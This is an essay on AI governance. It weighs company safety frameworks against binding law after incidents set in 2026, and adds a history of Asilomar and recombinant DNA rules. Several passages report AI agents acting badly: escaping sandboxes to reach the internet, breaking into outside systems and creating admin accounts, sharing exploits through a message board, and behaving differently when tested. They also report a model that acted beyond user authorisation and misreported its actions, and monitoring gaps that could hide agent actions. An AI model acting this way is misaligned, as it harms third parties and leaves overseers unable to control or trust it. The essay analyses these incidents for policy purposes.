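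The government's own systems had also missed the break-in. Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026) reported that Albanese wanted the investigation to find out why.

### Regulating without a full explanation

If people could govern only what they understand, they could not have governed much of medicine either. Doctors prescribed aspirin for about 70 years before John Vane explained in 1971 how it reduces pain and inflammation. Regulators can judge a drug by its results in trials, limit the dose, and watch for side effects once it is on sale. Engineers set the maximum load of a bridge well below the load at which they expect it to fail, partly to allow for flaws they have not found. Amodei himself notes that people understand, and sometimes control, systems such as economies at the level of principles but not in detail.

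Statistics shows how trials can work without a causal explanation. Suppose a developer runs n independent tests of a system and sees no serious failure. If the true failure rate is p, the chance of such a clean record is

(1 − p)^n.

If a system passes n tests without a failure, the highest failure rate that remains reasonably plausible, using a 5% threshold, is about 3/n. After 3,000 clean tests, the developer can be fairly confident that the system fails less than once in 1,000 uses, even if nobody knows why it works.

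A developer needs far more tests to show that failures are very rare. In August, Anthropic's software blocked one in 47,000 decisions. To show that serious failures were rarer than that, a developer would need to run about 141,000 tests without a serious failure.

The calculation also assumes that the tests resemble the system's real use and that the system stays the same, but updating a model changes it. Models can also behave differently when they detect a test.

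How often a model misbehaves also depends on the setting in which it runs. After the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI found that a model's tendency to compromise infrastructure during ExploitGym could fall more than 100-fold when it ran with the instructions and software of ordinary ChatGPT. If a developer measured one such failure in 100,000 runs of its commercial product, the rate in its research environment might be one in 1,000. A regulator who relied on the commercial figure would underestimate the danger in the kind of environment where the attack began.

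The tests may not be independent either. One patient's reaction to a drug normally has no effect on the next patient's. But in July, agents shared what they discovered, and hundreds of others used it. A failure rate measured by testing agents in isolation is weak evidence of how a group that can communicate will behave.

Limits on what an agent can reach depend less on predicting its behaviour. If an agent cannot reach the internet, its developer does not have to foresee everything it might do there. But OpenAI's agents got past this kind of limit, and the company concluded that it needed several independent safeguards. Three safeguards that each fail once in 100 attempts will all fail together once in a million attempts if their failures are independent, but once in 100 if one flaw defeats all three. In July the software store was a single weak point because it gave the agents both a message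 board and a way onto the internet.

How far poor understanding undermines a law therefore depends on what the law requires.

| Rule | What the developer has to know |
|---|---|
| Report the computation used in training | What its own training records contain |
| Explain why an applicant did not get a mortgage | Why the model gave that output |
| Keep agents off outside networks | Which ways around the barrier an agent could find |
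| Report serious incidents | What its models are doing, soon after they do it |
| Prove before release that a catastrophe is extremely unlikely | How the model will behave in conditions nobody has tested |

Developers can already comply with the rule on computation, and they could comply with the reporting rule much better than OpenAI's record in 2026 suggests. They cannot yet provide the proof in the last row for a frontier model, so a law that required it would in effect ban frontier models until the science improved. Many people would oppose such a law, but a state could enforce it. Amodei describes the same effect on a smaller scale, where laws that require lenders to explain mortgage decisions stop them from using models that nobody can explain.

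A law could also require interpretability tests. Amodei argued in 2025 that this would be premature because it was unclear what such a law should require of companies. He preferred a rule that companies disclose their safety practices, including how they use interpretability to test models before release. The Jacobian lens is an advance since then, but its gaps are still too large for a regulator to pass a model on the grounds that the lens found no problems.

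### Law and self-governance need the same knowledge

If developers do not understand their models, their own promises are also in doubt. A company that promises to stop work when a model becomes too dangerous needs to know when that has happened, just as a regulator would. On 27 June OpenAI's staff could have halted the evaluation without asking anyone outside the company, but they looked into the alert and decided that halting was unnecessary.

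The same difficulty affects a proposal now before Congress. According to WPXI, some lawmakers want certain AI companies to keep a "kill switch" to stop their systems in a breach. OpenAI already had the power to stop its evaluation in June, but it misjudged how serious the situation was.

Self-governance has the advantage of speed, because developers hold the models and the transcripts and can act within hours. During the first hours of 20 July, OpenAI's responders removed 22 administrator accounts that agents had created and disabled 311 parts of the software store that agents had used for messages. No outside authority could have done this as quickly. That speed is a good reason to leave emergency control with the developer, but it doesn't justify letting the developer decide whether to tell anyone else about the emergency.

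Lawmakers depend heavily on what companies decide to disclose. The Australian government learned of the Medicare breach when OpenAI chose to tell it, and METR could study only the period that OpenAI had selected. A government that bases its rules on such disclosures may regulate only the problems that companies have noticed and are willing to discuss. Companies that know more than the public can also use the public's ignorance as an argument against regulation.

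Binding law can reduce this dependence by requiring companies to keep records, monitor their agents and report what they find. A reporting duty alone could encourage companies to look less carefully, so that they have less to report. A duty to monitor would reduce that incentive, provided someone outside the company could check the monitoring.

The dispute over Astra's design points to another weakness of self-governance. A company may give up some ability to read its model's reasoning for better performance, and a competitor that refuses to do the same may fall behind. In Fortune's report, Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who now runs the forecasting organisation AI Futures Project, urged OpenAI to lead work on an industry-wide standard for readable reasoning. A voluntary standard would last only as long as the main developers kept to it. A law could bind them all, but it would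 need a reliable measure of how readable a model's reasoning is. For now, regulators would have to get much of the evidence for that measure from the developers.

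## How AI developers have governed themselves

Anthropic published safety rules for its own models in September 2023 and OpenAI followed in December, before the EU had adopted its AI Act. The main argument for self-governance is that developers have the knowledge to act quickly. On the night of 6 August 2026, for example, OpenAI concluded that it could not rule out "critical" hacking ability in its unreleased model Astra. The next day it announced that it was pausing internal Astra work that did not meet stricter security controls, according to OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026).

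Developers can also revise their rules whenever they like. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) took effect on 24 February, and less than five months later the company was using *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026). California's legislature, by comparison, must pass a bill to change a definition in SB 53.

Lawmakers can also copy company rules. GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* describes such policies as a foundation for the frontier AI laws of California, New York and the EU. Supporters of binding law can therefore value self-governance as a way to test rules before they become law.

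### How a company safety framework works

A company safety framework is a set of if-then commitments. The developer names a dangerous capability, decides how to test for it, and lists the safeguards required if a model has it. If the safeguards are not ready, the developer holds the model back.

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* has two levels, High and Critical. Models at the High level need safeguards before release, and those at the Critical level also need them during development, even if OpenAI never plans to release them. In cybersecurity, a model is Critical if it can find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and exploit them without human help, or if it can plan and carry out a new kind of attack on a well-protected target from a general instruction.

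OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) describes how the company applied these rules. Astra scored 100% on a benchmark of known flaws, but it might have seen those flaws in its training data. Staff built another test from 20 serious flaws that had become public more recently, all in V8, the software that runs JavaScript in Chrome. Astra did much better than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, and used two previously unknown flaws. In separate tests led by experts, it broke out of a well-protected browser and gained full control of an operating system from an ordinary user account. OpenAI concluded that Astra was Critical.

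The company then needed safeguards against criminal use of the model and unauthorised actions by the model itself. It trained Astra to refuse more requests for help with attacks, added monitoring that can stop a task, and limited the most advanced hacking features to a small group of testers. In OpenAI's tests, Astra refused 91.5% of prompts designed to get around its safeguards, compared with 59% for Sol. The rest got past this layer, but OpenAI had others behind it. The company judged the protection sufficient on 1 September and began the release two days later, as Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026) reported.

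At OpenAI, an internal Safety Advisory Group recommends which safeguards a model needs. The company's leaders can accept or reject its advice, and a board committee oversees their decisions. OpenAI's framework requires the leaders to make the risk sufficiently small, but they also decide what counts as sufficient, and they run the business that profits from releasing the model.

Outsiders also know little about how well OpenAI staffs its safety work. ETV Bharat's *OpenAI Slows Down AI Training After Cybersecurity Concerns Over New Model* (2026) cites a Financial Times report that OpenAI had dissolved its central Preparedness team. OpenAI denied this and said research leaders for each type of risk reported to its head of safety systems, Saachi Jain.

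### The pauses of 2026 and the withheld model

OpenAI slowed its work several times in the second half of 2026. On 18 August it announced that it had imposed a two-week pause on some reinforcement learning, in which software scores a model's attempts at tasks. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* attributes the company's new measures to the Hugging Face attack and the early evidence about Astra. The company restarted its largest planned training run on 28 August, after putting new safety and security requirements in place.

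OpenAI's stricter security caused significant expense and delay, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026), and its new monitoring added an estimated 20% to the computing power that the monitored models used. OpenAI also expected staff to pause the activity if they could not establish within 30 minutes that an alert about a serious breach was false.

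A month later, on 20 September, an OpenAI agent that was supposed to train offline got around its restrictions and reached a public chatbot. Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns* reports that monitoring software raised an alert after 15 minutes, but that OpenAI took about two and a half hours to stop the run. The 30-minute rule probably covered this run, so staff seem to have missed the deadline. No outside authority could penalise OpenAI for that, because the company had set the deadline itself.

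OpenAI then paused training of its most capable models for 11 days, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*. During the pause it set teams of AI agents to break out of its research environments. The agents found several ways out, including some that led to the live internet, and the company fixed the flaws before it resumed training on 1 October. But OpenAI itself decided when the repairs were good enough. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that METR and Redwood Research had found other weaknesses in a pilot review earlier in the year, including one that could have hidden hundreds of an agent's actions from monitoring. OpenAI told the two groups that it had repaired all the weaknesses affecting its production safeguards, but they had not verified the repairs.

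On 28 September OpenAI said it had shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. Rai (2026) reports in *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* that the model sometimes went beyond what users had authorised and misreported what it had done. Jain described a trade-off in which the new model was less likely to give up on difficult tasks but more likely to press on without permission. The Free Press Journal's *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor': OpenAI Scraps GPT-6.1 Astra Launch Over Safety Concerns* called this a rare case of a major developer withholding a model on safety grounds.

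Anthropic also halted some training and evaluations in August. By then it had found evidence that its models had broken into real systems during evaluations, according to The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI To Rewrite Preparedness Framework, Pauses Frontier RL Training*.

| Restraint in 2026 | What came before it | Had outsiders already suffered harm? |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI pauses some work on Astra, 7 August | Tests of Astra | Not from Astra |
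| OpenAI pauses some reinforcement learning, announced 18 August | The Hugging Face attack and the tests of Astra | Yes |
| Anthropic halts some training and evaluations, August | Break-ins by its models | Yes |
| OpenAI pauses its most capable models, September | An agent's escape from offline training | No reported damage, but the agent had got out |
| OpenAI shelves GPT-6.1 Astra, 28 September | Internal tests | No reports of any from this model |

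The decision on GPT-6.1 is the best evidence for self-governance. OpenAI gave up a product it had been about to sell, though no law required it to and nobody outside the company had to be hurt first. But it could still sell the existing Astra, so it gave up less than a company with no other product would have. OpenAI was also under intense scrutiny after the attack on Hugging Face, and it is hard to know whether it would have been as cautious a year earlier.

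The timing also suggests that frameworks work best when staff are testing a particular model for a problem they already have in mind, as they were in both cases where developers held back before any harm occurred. In the Hugging Face attack, the danger came from the test setup itself, which OpenAI had not examined closely enough.

### When companies weaken their promises

Anthropic's framework originally went further than any of these pauses by promising that the company would stop developing and deploying its models if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before they reached the next danger level. Anthropic dropped that promise in February 2026, when it had not yet defined most of the higher levels.

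Anthropic (2026) gave several reasons in its announcement, including that its tests could not clearly show when a model had crossed a threshold. Its models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so the company could no longer argue that the risk was low, but the results did not prove that the risk was high. Anthropic supported a long laboratory trial to find out more, but the results were still ambiguous, and more powerful models were available by the time such studies finished. The company had acted cautiously when results were ambiguous, but it could not use them to persuade competitors or governments to do the same.

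Companies also could not achieve some of the safeguards on their own. Anthropic cited a report by RAND, a research organisation, which found that protecting a model's weights from the most capable state hackers was "currently not possible" and would probably need help from national security agencies.

The remaining reasons were competition and politics. Anthropic argued that if one developer paused while others went ahead, those with the weakest protections "would set the pace" (Shapero, 2026, *Anthropic narrows AI safety policy pledge*). The heads of Anthropic and Google DeepMind had both suggested that no company could slow down alone without help from regulators, according to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*.

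The new policy separates what Anthropic will do regardless of its competitors from what it thinks the whole industry should do. Anthropic has to publish safety goals and grade its own progress, but it does not treat the goals as firm commitments. It also has to publish a report on the risks of its models every three to six months, with an outside review in certain circumstances. None of its models required an outside review when the policy took effect.

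thezvi, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, writes that many outsiders who follow the company closely think it broke its commitments. Anthropic can reply that a company which announces a change openly has at least deceived nobody. But a pledge to stop is useful mainly because others can count on it when stopping becomes expensive. Anthropic kept to its framework while the safeguards came at what it called reasonable cost, and removed the pledge before the more expensive levels arrived.

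OpenAI is also rewriting its framework as its models reach thresholds it first set out in 2023. The company says it is tightening its standards, but it can revise its rules at will and so could relax them later.

Outside testing also depends on developers' goodwill. In September 2026 the Financial Times reported that Anthropic had released Claude Mythos 5.1 without first giving it to the UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests frontier models. The Next Web's *Anthropic skipped UK pre-release tests for Mythos 5.1, the FT reports* adds that the company had not explained why, and that The Next Web had not verified the story. ITPro's *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body* says this was the first time the institute had been left out of pre-release testing of an Anthropic model. The British government replied that it continued to work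 closely with Anthropic and had tested Astra the week before.

The institute's work on Astra shows what such testing can add. In OpenAI's own simulations, Sol tried to break into surrounding security systems in 56% of tests and Astra never did. But Mint reports that the institute found Astra more likely than Sol to carry out unauthorised attacks on a simulated software supply chain. Both results may be right, because the tests measured different behaviour, but OpenAI's figures alone would have given too favourable a picture of Astra.

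### The wider record of soft law

Frontier companies account for only a small part of soft law. Gutierrez and Marchant introduced their database of 634 soft law programmes for AI in *How soft law is used in AI governance*. About two-thirds of the programmes had no public enforcement mechanism.

However, the figure covers programmes from 2001 to 2019. Tech Monitor reports that about 90% of them appeared in the last three of those years. Most predate the frameworks of frontier companies by at least four years. Some organisations without a public mechanism may also have enforced their guidelines privately.

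Marchant wrote for the Carnegie Council that two features made soft law more effective. One is credible indirect enforcement, such as journals' conditions for publishing stem cell research. The other is legitimacy, which means that the people affected accept the rules as fair and the rule-makers as entitled to set them.

Company safety frameworks are weak because no outside body controls something that frontier developers need, as journals control publication for scientists, and because the public has no part in choosing the companies' thresholds. A large customer or an insurer could play a role similar to the journals' by refusing to deal with developers that broke their own rules. Gutierrez (2021), in *Transitioning From Ideas to Action*, calls the need for aligned incentives the most cited weakness of soft law. Marchant made the related point that companies have less reason to follow guidelines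 that reduce their profits.

### The White House accord

In September 2026, Trump and the leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed an accord meant to give the whole industry similar controls. Business Standard's *US AI accord* describes four layers of oversight.

Each company monitors its models for dangerous capabilities in areas such as cybersecurity and biology, and makes sure the models do not break into other systems. An internal team checks that this monitoring works, and so does an independent outside auditor or evaluator. An independent committee of the board receives the reports and makes sure the company fixes any problems.

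In the summer of 2026, OpenAI's leaders missed the significance of the agents' message board. An internal team assigned to follow up staff reports might have noticed it.

No one can enforce the accord because it is neither a statute nor a regulation. Ignoring it is not an offence, and no agency or court can fine a company for doing so. The accord has no common auditor or standard test method, so two companies could pass very different audits and both claim to comply, though the companies agreed to meet regularly to develop standards. None of the four layers requires companies to publish audit findings, so the public has little way to tell whether a company has complied.

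The accord's signatories accept that "it may make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations," according to The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026). If the accord's controls become normal practice, courts could also give them some legal weight without action by Congress.

### The competition problem

Anthropic's argument about competitors has the same structure as the prisoner's dilemma from game theory. Suppose firms A and B have each finished a new model. Each can take three months to test it properly or release it now. In the table, the first number is A's payoff and the second is B's.

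| | B waits | B releases now |
|---|---|---|
| **A waits** | 6, 6 | 1, 8 |
| **A releases now** | 8, 1 | 3, 3 |

If B waits, A gets 8 by releasing and 6 by waiting. If B releases, A gets 3 by releasing and 1 by waiting. Releasing is therefore better for A whatever B does, and the same is true for B. Both release and get 3 each, though each would get 6 if both waited. This happens even if neither firm is reckless. The table omits any harm to the public, which would make the outcome worse.

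Suppose a law fines any firm that releases an untested model an amount F, and the regulator catches a violation with probability q. The expected fine is q × F. With a fine of 6 and a 50% chance of detection, the expected fine is 3, so the expected payoff from releasing an untested model falls by 3.

| | B waits | B releases now |
|---|---|---|
| **A waits** | 6, 6 | 1, 5 |
| **A releases now** | 5, 1 | 0, 0 |

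Each firm now does better by waiting, whatever the other does, so both wait and get 6. The firms gain from the law, which helps explain why some heads of AI companies ask for regulation.

The law works only if the expected fine is greater than 2, the advantage of releasing early. If the regulator has few staff and catches one violation in five, the expected fine for a penalty of 6 is only 1.2, and both firms go back to releasing early. At that detection rate, the penalty would have to exceed 10.

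The law also has to cover both firms. If B is in a country where the law doesn't apply, B still releases, and A gets 1 by obeying. The argument about China has the same form. It counts against a voluntary pledge by A as much as against a national law, since A would be alone in waiting either way.

Firms might also cooperate without a law, because they compete over many models and not just one. Suppose each waits as long as the other does, but releases early forever after if the other breaks the arrangement. Let d, between 0 and 1, be the weight that a firm gives to its payoff in the next round compared with this one. Waiting is at least as good as breaking the arrangement if

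6/(1 − d) ≥ 8 + 3d/(1 − d),

which holds when d is at least 0.4. A firm that cares moderately about the future would wait. Molecular biologists managed a voluntary halt in 1974, and Altman and Amodei called for a slower pace across the AI industry in September 2026. But each firm has to be able to see what the others are doing, and much AI development happens in private. A firm that expects its next model to give it a permanent lead also has little reason to care about later rounds.

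### Liability, trust and the threat of regulation

Defenders of self-governance can reply that the first payoff table exaggerates the reward for an early release. A company whose model causes damage may have to pay compensation, may lose customers, and may provoke the regulation it wanted to avoid. These losses work like a fine, so a firm that expects them to exceed 2 will wait even without a new statute.

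Companies seem to respond to commercial pressure. Marchant thinks that guidelines for self-driving vehicles could work because manufacturers want to avoid formal regulation, which could cost them more. He adds that insurers can push companies to follow soft law by refusing to cover those that do not. OpenAI has told more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity by its agents, which gives it a strong commercial reason to prevent more of it.

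Liability does least to deter companies from risking the largest harms, because a company cannot pay more than it has. Suppose a firm gains 2 by releasing a system early, but the release has a 1% chance of causing harm worth 1,000, and the firm can pay at most 50 before going bankrupt. The expected harm to the public is 10, but the firm's expected loss is only 0.5, so it still expects to gain from the release. The prospect of losing customers' trust is also a limited deterrent, because customers cannot punish failures they never hear about.

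The threat of regulation restrains companies only if they believe it. When Anthropic dropped its pledge to pause, it blamed "heightened competition" and a lack of effective regulation, according to Firstpost's *Anthropic no longer bound by its own AI safety pauses*. If that explanation is right, legislatures that decline to regulate because companies have made safety promises remove one reason for the companies to keep those promises.

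## Recombinant DNA: rules written by scientists

The biologists who met at Asilomar in 1975 took the threat of regulation seriously. They had stopped some of their own experiments and hoped to resume them under rules written by scientists, before politicians wrote stricter ones. They largely succeeded. Congress considered several bills on recombinant DNA but passed none, and the technique became the basis of a large industry. But people who cite the biologists as a model of self-governance usually understate how much the state helped them.

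### From a telephone call to a moratorium

In June 1971 Janet Mertz, a graduate student in Paul Berg's group, told a workshop in Cold Spring Harbor, New York, about Berg's plan to put genes from the monkey virus SV40 into bacteria. Robert Pollack, a microbiologist there, telephoned Berg to object. *Asilomar and Recombinant DNA* (Fredrickson, 1991) recounts that Berg asked other scientists for their views before he put the experiment off that autumn. Donald Fredrickson had helped to make the policy he described, since he ran the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main US funder of medical research, after these events.

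Berg then organised a first, less famous meeting at Asilomar in January 1973 on the dangers of tumour viruses in laboratories. About 100 scientists reviewed the evidence and found no proof that any known virus had caused cancer in people. Several million people had received polio vaccine contaminated with SV40, and the available data showed no change in their rate of cancer. This was reassuring about the virus itself, but scientists still did not know how a bacterium carrying the virus's genes would behave.

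Recombinant DNA became a wider concern that June, when Herbert Boyer told a conference in New Hampshire that he and his colleagues had joined two plasmids, small rings of DNA that bacteria can pass to one another. Two listeners asked for a discussion of the hazards. On the last morning the participants voted to ask the National Academy of Sciences for a study and to publish the request. The academy put Berg in charge.

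His committee met for one day in April 1974 and published its letter in July. It asked scientists everywhere to put off two types of experiment until they understood the hazards better or could prevent the organisms from spreading. One type would give bacteria new resistance to antibiotics or the ability to make toxins. The other would join DNA from animal viruses to DNA that copies itself, such as a plasmid. The committee also asked NIH to set up an advisory committee and write guidelines, so from the beginning its members wanted a government agency to take over. That summer, a state research agency in France imposed a similar moratorium through its grant reviews.

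### The meeting of February 1975

About 150 scientists from 13 countries met at Asilomar from 24 to 27 February 1975, with 16 journalists present. They disagreed about how much caution was necessary. A panel on plasmids proposed a long, restrictive classification of experiments. Most of the panel on animal viruses thought the existing rules for cancer viruses would be enough for nearly all work, although one member, Andrew Lewis, refused to sign. James Watson, who had signed the 1974 letter, now wanted the moratorium to end without detailed restrictions.

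Sydney Brenner, a molecular biologist from Cambridge in England, led a session on using bacteria and viruses too weak to survive outside the laboratory. This idea made agreement easier because an escape would matter less. *Biosafety and Biosecurity in Containment* sums up the meeting's two principles. Scientists should consider containment when they design an experiment, and the strength of the containment should match the estimated risk as closely as possible.

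The scientists discussed law mainly on the third evening, when Roger Dworkin and two other lawyers addressed them. In *Science, Society, and the Expert Town Meeting*, Dworkin (1978) describes telling them that they might be liable if their work injured anyone. Lawyers would have found this elementary, but it struck the scientists as "novel, shocking, and frightening". He suggested that they err on the side of overregulating themselves if they wanted to avoid outside control. The organisers spent most of that night drafting the conference statement, and several told him the next day that the legal discussion had greatly influenced it. Fear of binding law was therefore one reason for the caution shown in the best-known example of scientific self-governance.

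On the last morning, the scientists had about three hours to debate a 2,500-word statement, and members proposed amendments almost too fast to write down. Four or five people voted against it. The moratorium had lasted about seven months. On 28 February, the day after the meeting ended, NIH's new Recombinant DNA Advisory Committee adopted the statement as interim rules for federally funded laboratories.

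### How the NIH Guidelines worked

NIH issued its full guidelines on 23 June 1976. NIH's *Guidelines. Recombinant DNA research* notes that the guidelines replaced the Asilomar statement, which would have allowed research under less strict conditions. Scientists graded each kind of experiment by its estimated risk, and the grade determined two kinds of containment.

Physical containment had four levels, P1 to P4. P1 was an ordinary laboratory with basic precautions. A P3 laboratory had restricted access, air that flowed inwards, and cabinets for work that might release droplets. P4 was a sealed facility, where staff changed their clothes on entering and showered before leaving.

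Biological containment depended on the organism. For *E. coli* it had three levels, beginning with EK1, the standard laboratory strain K-12. EK2 strains had additional defects. Roy Curtiss of the University of Alabama developed one that could not build its cell wall without a chemical that the laboratory supplied. In tests that imitated conditions outside the laboratory, no more than one EK2 bacterium in 100 million could maintain the inserted DNA. EK3 strains also had to pass tests in animals or people.

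A researcher could partly exchange one kind of containment for the other. For example, random fragments of primate DNA could be cloned in a P4 laboratory with an EK2 strain or in a P3 laboratory with an EK3 strain. The guidelines prohibited some experiments, including work with DNA from the most dangerous pathogens and the deliberate release of altered organisms into the environment.

A rough calculation shows why the biologists wanted both kinds. If V is the volume that escapes, c is the number of bacteria in each millilitre, and s is the fraction that survive, the number of survivors is

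N = V × c × s.

A dense culture has about a billion bacteria per millilitre. If one millilitre of an EK2 culture spills and one bacterium in 100 million survives, about 10 remain alive. If ten litres spill, about 100,000 do. Physical containment limits the volume that spills, and biological containment limits the fraction that survives. The calculation assumes that bacteria survive as rarely in a real drain as in the tests.

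The grades were largely guesses, because scientists often considered the experiments that would have measured the risks too dangerous to do. This made the power to revise the grades important. In 1977 specialists at a meeting in Falmouth, Massachusetts, concluded that K-12 was very unlikely to turn into a dangerous gut bacterium. NIH substantially relaxed the guidelines at the end of 1978 and revised them about every three months for several years afterwards. If a statute had fixed the grades, each change to them would have required a new act.

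### Who had to obey

The Congressional Research Service (1982) explained that the original guidelines bound only research that NIH supported. Other federal agencies then agreed to apply them to the research they funded. The guidelines were not law, but an agency could enforce them on anyone who received its money.

Losing federal funding was a serious sanction for a university biologist, who could do little without grants. Martin Cline, a doctor at the University of California, Los Angeles, lost part of his after he tried gene therapy on two patients abroad in 1980 without the required approvals. Each university also needed a biosafety committee to review its scientists' experiments. These committees were close enough to notice an unapproved project, though their members often worked for the same institution as the people they supervised.

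Private companies had no such obligation. Many voluntarily sent NIH information about their projects and asked for approval, but they could ignore the guidelines without losing a grant. This gap grew as companies took up the technique. Scheffler (2025), in *Asilomar Goes Underground*, a history of recombinant DNA rules around Boston, estimates that commercial applications soon accounted for at least 95% of its use. The guidelines had the most force in university research, which the scientists at Asilomar knew best.

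| Source of restraint | Whom it covered | What a violator could lose |
|---|---|---|
| Moratorium, 1974 | Scientists who chose to join | The respect of colleagues |
| NIH Guidelines, 1976 | Laboratories with federal research money | Their funding |
| Cambridge ordinance, 1977 | Anyone doing such work in the city | Legal permission to do it |
| Liability law | Anyone whose work injured someone | Damages awarded by a court |

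### The Cambridge ordinance

On the day NIH issued its guidelines, the city council of Cambridge, Massachusetts, held a heated, televised meeting about whether to ban recombinant DNA research, according to Xconomy's *Amid Gene Editing Worry, A Return To Biotech’s 1st “Asilomar Moment”* (2015). Harvard University wanted to build a P3 laboratory in the city. Some of its biologists objected, and the mayor, Alfred Vellucci, learned of the plan from a newspaper article. Many of his supporters lived near factories and had long complained that nobody considered their health when choosing sites for dangerous work.

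The council imposed a three-month moratorium and appointed a review board, whose members included clerical workers, physicians, neighbourhood leaders and a sociologist. The board recommended in January 1977 that research continue under the NIH rules, with additional restrictions. The council made these recommendations law by changing the city's public health ordinances. The new ordinance banned work that required P4 containment and created a city committee to oversee the universities' own committees. It went beyond the NIH rules in other ways too. According to the National Library of Medicine, a university's biohazard committee had to include representatives of laboratory technicians, and workers had to have specific safety training.

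The city's rules hindered research. David Baltimore, a Nobel laureate at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), complained that he could not do experiments that NIH allowed. Harvard biologists had to borrow laboratory space elsewhere until their own was ready.

Binding law also came fairly quickly in this case. NIH took almost 16 months after Asilomar to issue its guidelines, while the Cambridge council went from its first hearing to an ordinance in about eight. The council's task was somewhat easier because it could borrow most of its technical rules from NIH. But this borrowing is also a reason to doubt that lawmakers must choose between expert rules and enforceable ones.

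Scheffler's most surprising finding is that Biogen, one of the first biotechnology firms, helped Cambridge replace its lost recombinant DNA rules. When Biogen considered locating there in 1980, it discovered that the city had accidentally repealed the rules two years earlier. The firm worked with the city on a new ordinance, which the council passed in April 1981 by eight votes to one. Biogen accepted inspections, health monitoring of its workers and fees to pay for them. It objected to a full permit review every year, because the city could then have closed an expensive plant at any review.

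Another firm, the Genetics Institute, first tried neighbouring Somerville, which had no recombinant DNA ordinance. Around 200 residents came to discuss the plan, and the city seemed ready to ban the work. The firm gave up on the site and opened a laboratory in Boston after another dispute with residents, then moved to Cambridge in 1982. Without rules, it had been more exposed to public alarm than it would have been under strict ones.

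Lenders also preferred settled rules. A laboratory could cost four times as much as ordinary offices and was hard to convert to another use, so a bank risked a heavy loss if local opposition stopped the work. Long after the public debate had faded, lenders and landlords were still asking the city for proof that it had approved a firm. Towns around Boston copied the Cambridge model to attract companies, and by 2024 the area had 90 local rules.

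Scheffler makes a good case that binding rules helped firms plan and borrow, but he does not show that the rules created the industry. Biogen's advisers mainly wanted to be near Harvard and MIT. Biotechnology also grew quickly in California, where firms chose towns with looser rules and executives publicly condemned local regulation. The safer conclusion is that strict but predictable rules did not drive the industry away, although many scientists in 1977 feared they would.

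### The failed federal bills

A federal committee recommended a new law in March 1977 because existing statutes did not clearly cover all recombinant DNA work, especially in private companies. Senator Edward Kennedy proposed an independent national commission with power over the whole field, and would have let states and cities adopt stricter rules. A rival bill from Representative Paul Rogers left control with the health department and would have overridden most local rules. Kennedy had complained that the Asilomar scientists "were making public policy. And they were making it in private", as quoted in *CRISPR Democracy* in Issues in Science and Technology.

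Universities and scientific societies lobbied hard against the bills, objecting particularly to the commission and to a patchwork of local laws. Their new evidence included the conclusions from Falmouth and Stanley Cohen's report that bacteria could join DNA from different species without a scientist's help. Cohen's finding suggested that some of the new combinations already occurred in nature. Kennedy withdrew support for his own bill in the autumn of 1977. Narrower bills in 1978 would have extended the NIH rules to industry, but Congress did not pass them either.

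The effect of the evidence is hard to separate from that of the lobbying, because the scientists who opposed the bills also supplied most of the evidence. The NIH Guidelines also weakened the case for a statute, since legislators could point to rules that already existed. Slow procedure does not seem to have been the main reason the bills failed, because legislators had drafted them within about two years of Asilomar, before support fell. Rinehart's argument for waiting fits this history fairly well, because legislators learned that the risk was smaller than they had feared. But waiting was less risky partly because the guidelines and local ordinances already controlled much of the work.

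### The Coordinated Framework

In June 1986 the Reagan administration published the Coordinated Framework for Regulation of Biotechnology, which relied on existing statutes and divided the products of genetic engineering among agencies by use. The Food and Drug Administration regulated medicines and food, the Department of Agriculture plants and plant pests, and the Environmental Protection Agency pesticides and certain microorganisms.

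The policy was to regulate the product rather than the process that made it. A company that made insulin with altered bacteria needed the same kind of approval as one that extracted it from pigs. The approval rules were binding laws with penalties, so commercial biotechnology never depended on self-governance alone. This approach supports Bennett Moses's view that existing law can often handle new technology.

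However, a product can fall between old categories or into several at once. The administration set up a committee of five agencies to coordinate their work, but by early 1990 the Environmental Protection Agency was refusing to attend until the others agreed to reform it. The framework also left most research with no oversight beyond the containment rules.

### Success or a narrowed debate

Berg considered Asilomar a brilliant success. In 2008 he wrote in *Nature* that it had enabled geneticists "to push research to its limits without endangering public health". Baskin, Gatter and colleagues (2016), in *Self-Regulation of Science*, likewise credit the NIH Guidelines with four decades of successful self-regulation. They stress that researchers were willing to pause exciting work and talk openly to outsiders.

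In *CRISPR Democracy*, Sheila Jasanoff, Benjamin Hurlbut and Krishanu Saha object that the scientists decided what counted as a risk. The programme at Asilomar excluded ethics and the deliberate use of altered organisms as weapons. Participants said little about industrial production or who would own the results, and they left aside the release of engineered organisms such as crops, which later caused bitter disputes. *CRISPR Democracy* also describes self-regulation as a very successful tactic for avoiding early legislation. Dworkin had raised a related objection in 1978, arguing that even if scientists regulate themselves honestly, they cannot refute the charge that they are foxes guarding the chicken coop.

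The criticism of the agenda is largely right, but scientists were not the only people who narrowed it. The review board in Cambridge also concentrated on safety and considered the "philosophical issues" of genetic engineering to be outside its task. Residents and their representatives added a wider idea of safety. They asked about ventilation near a daycare centre and whether waste could leak into basements from East Cambridge's wooden sewers, which experts on bacterial genetics had little reason to know about.

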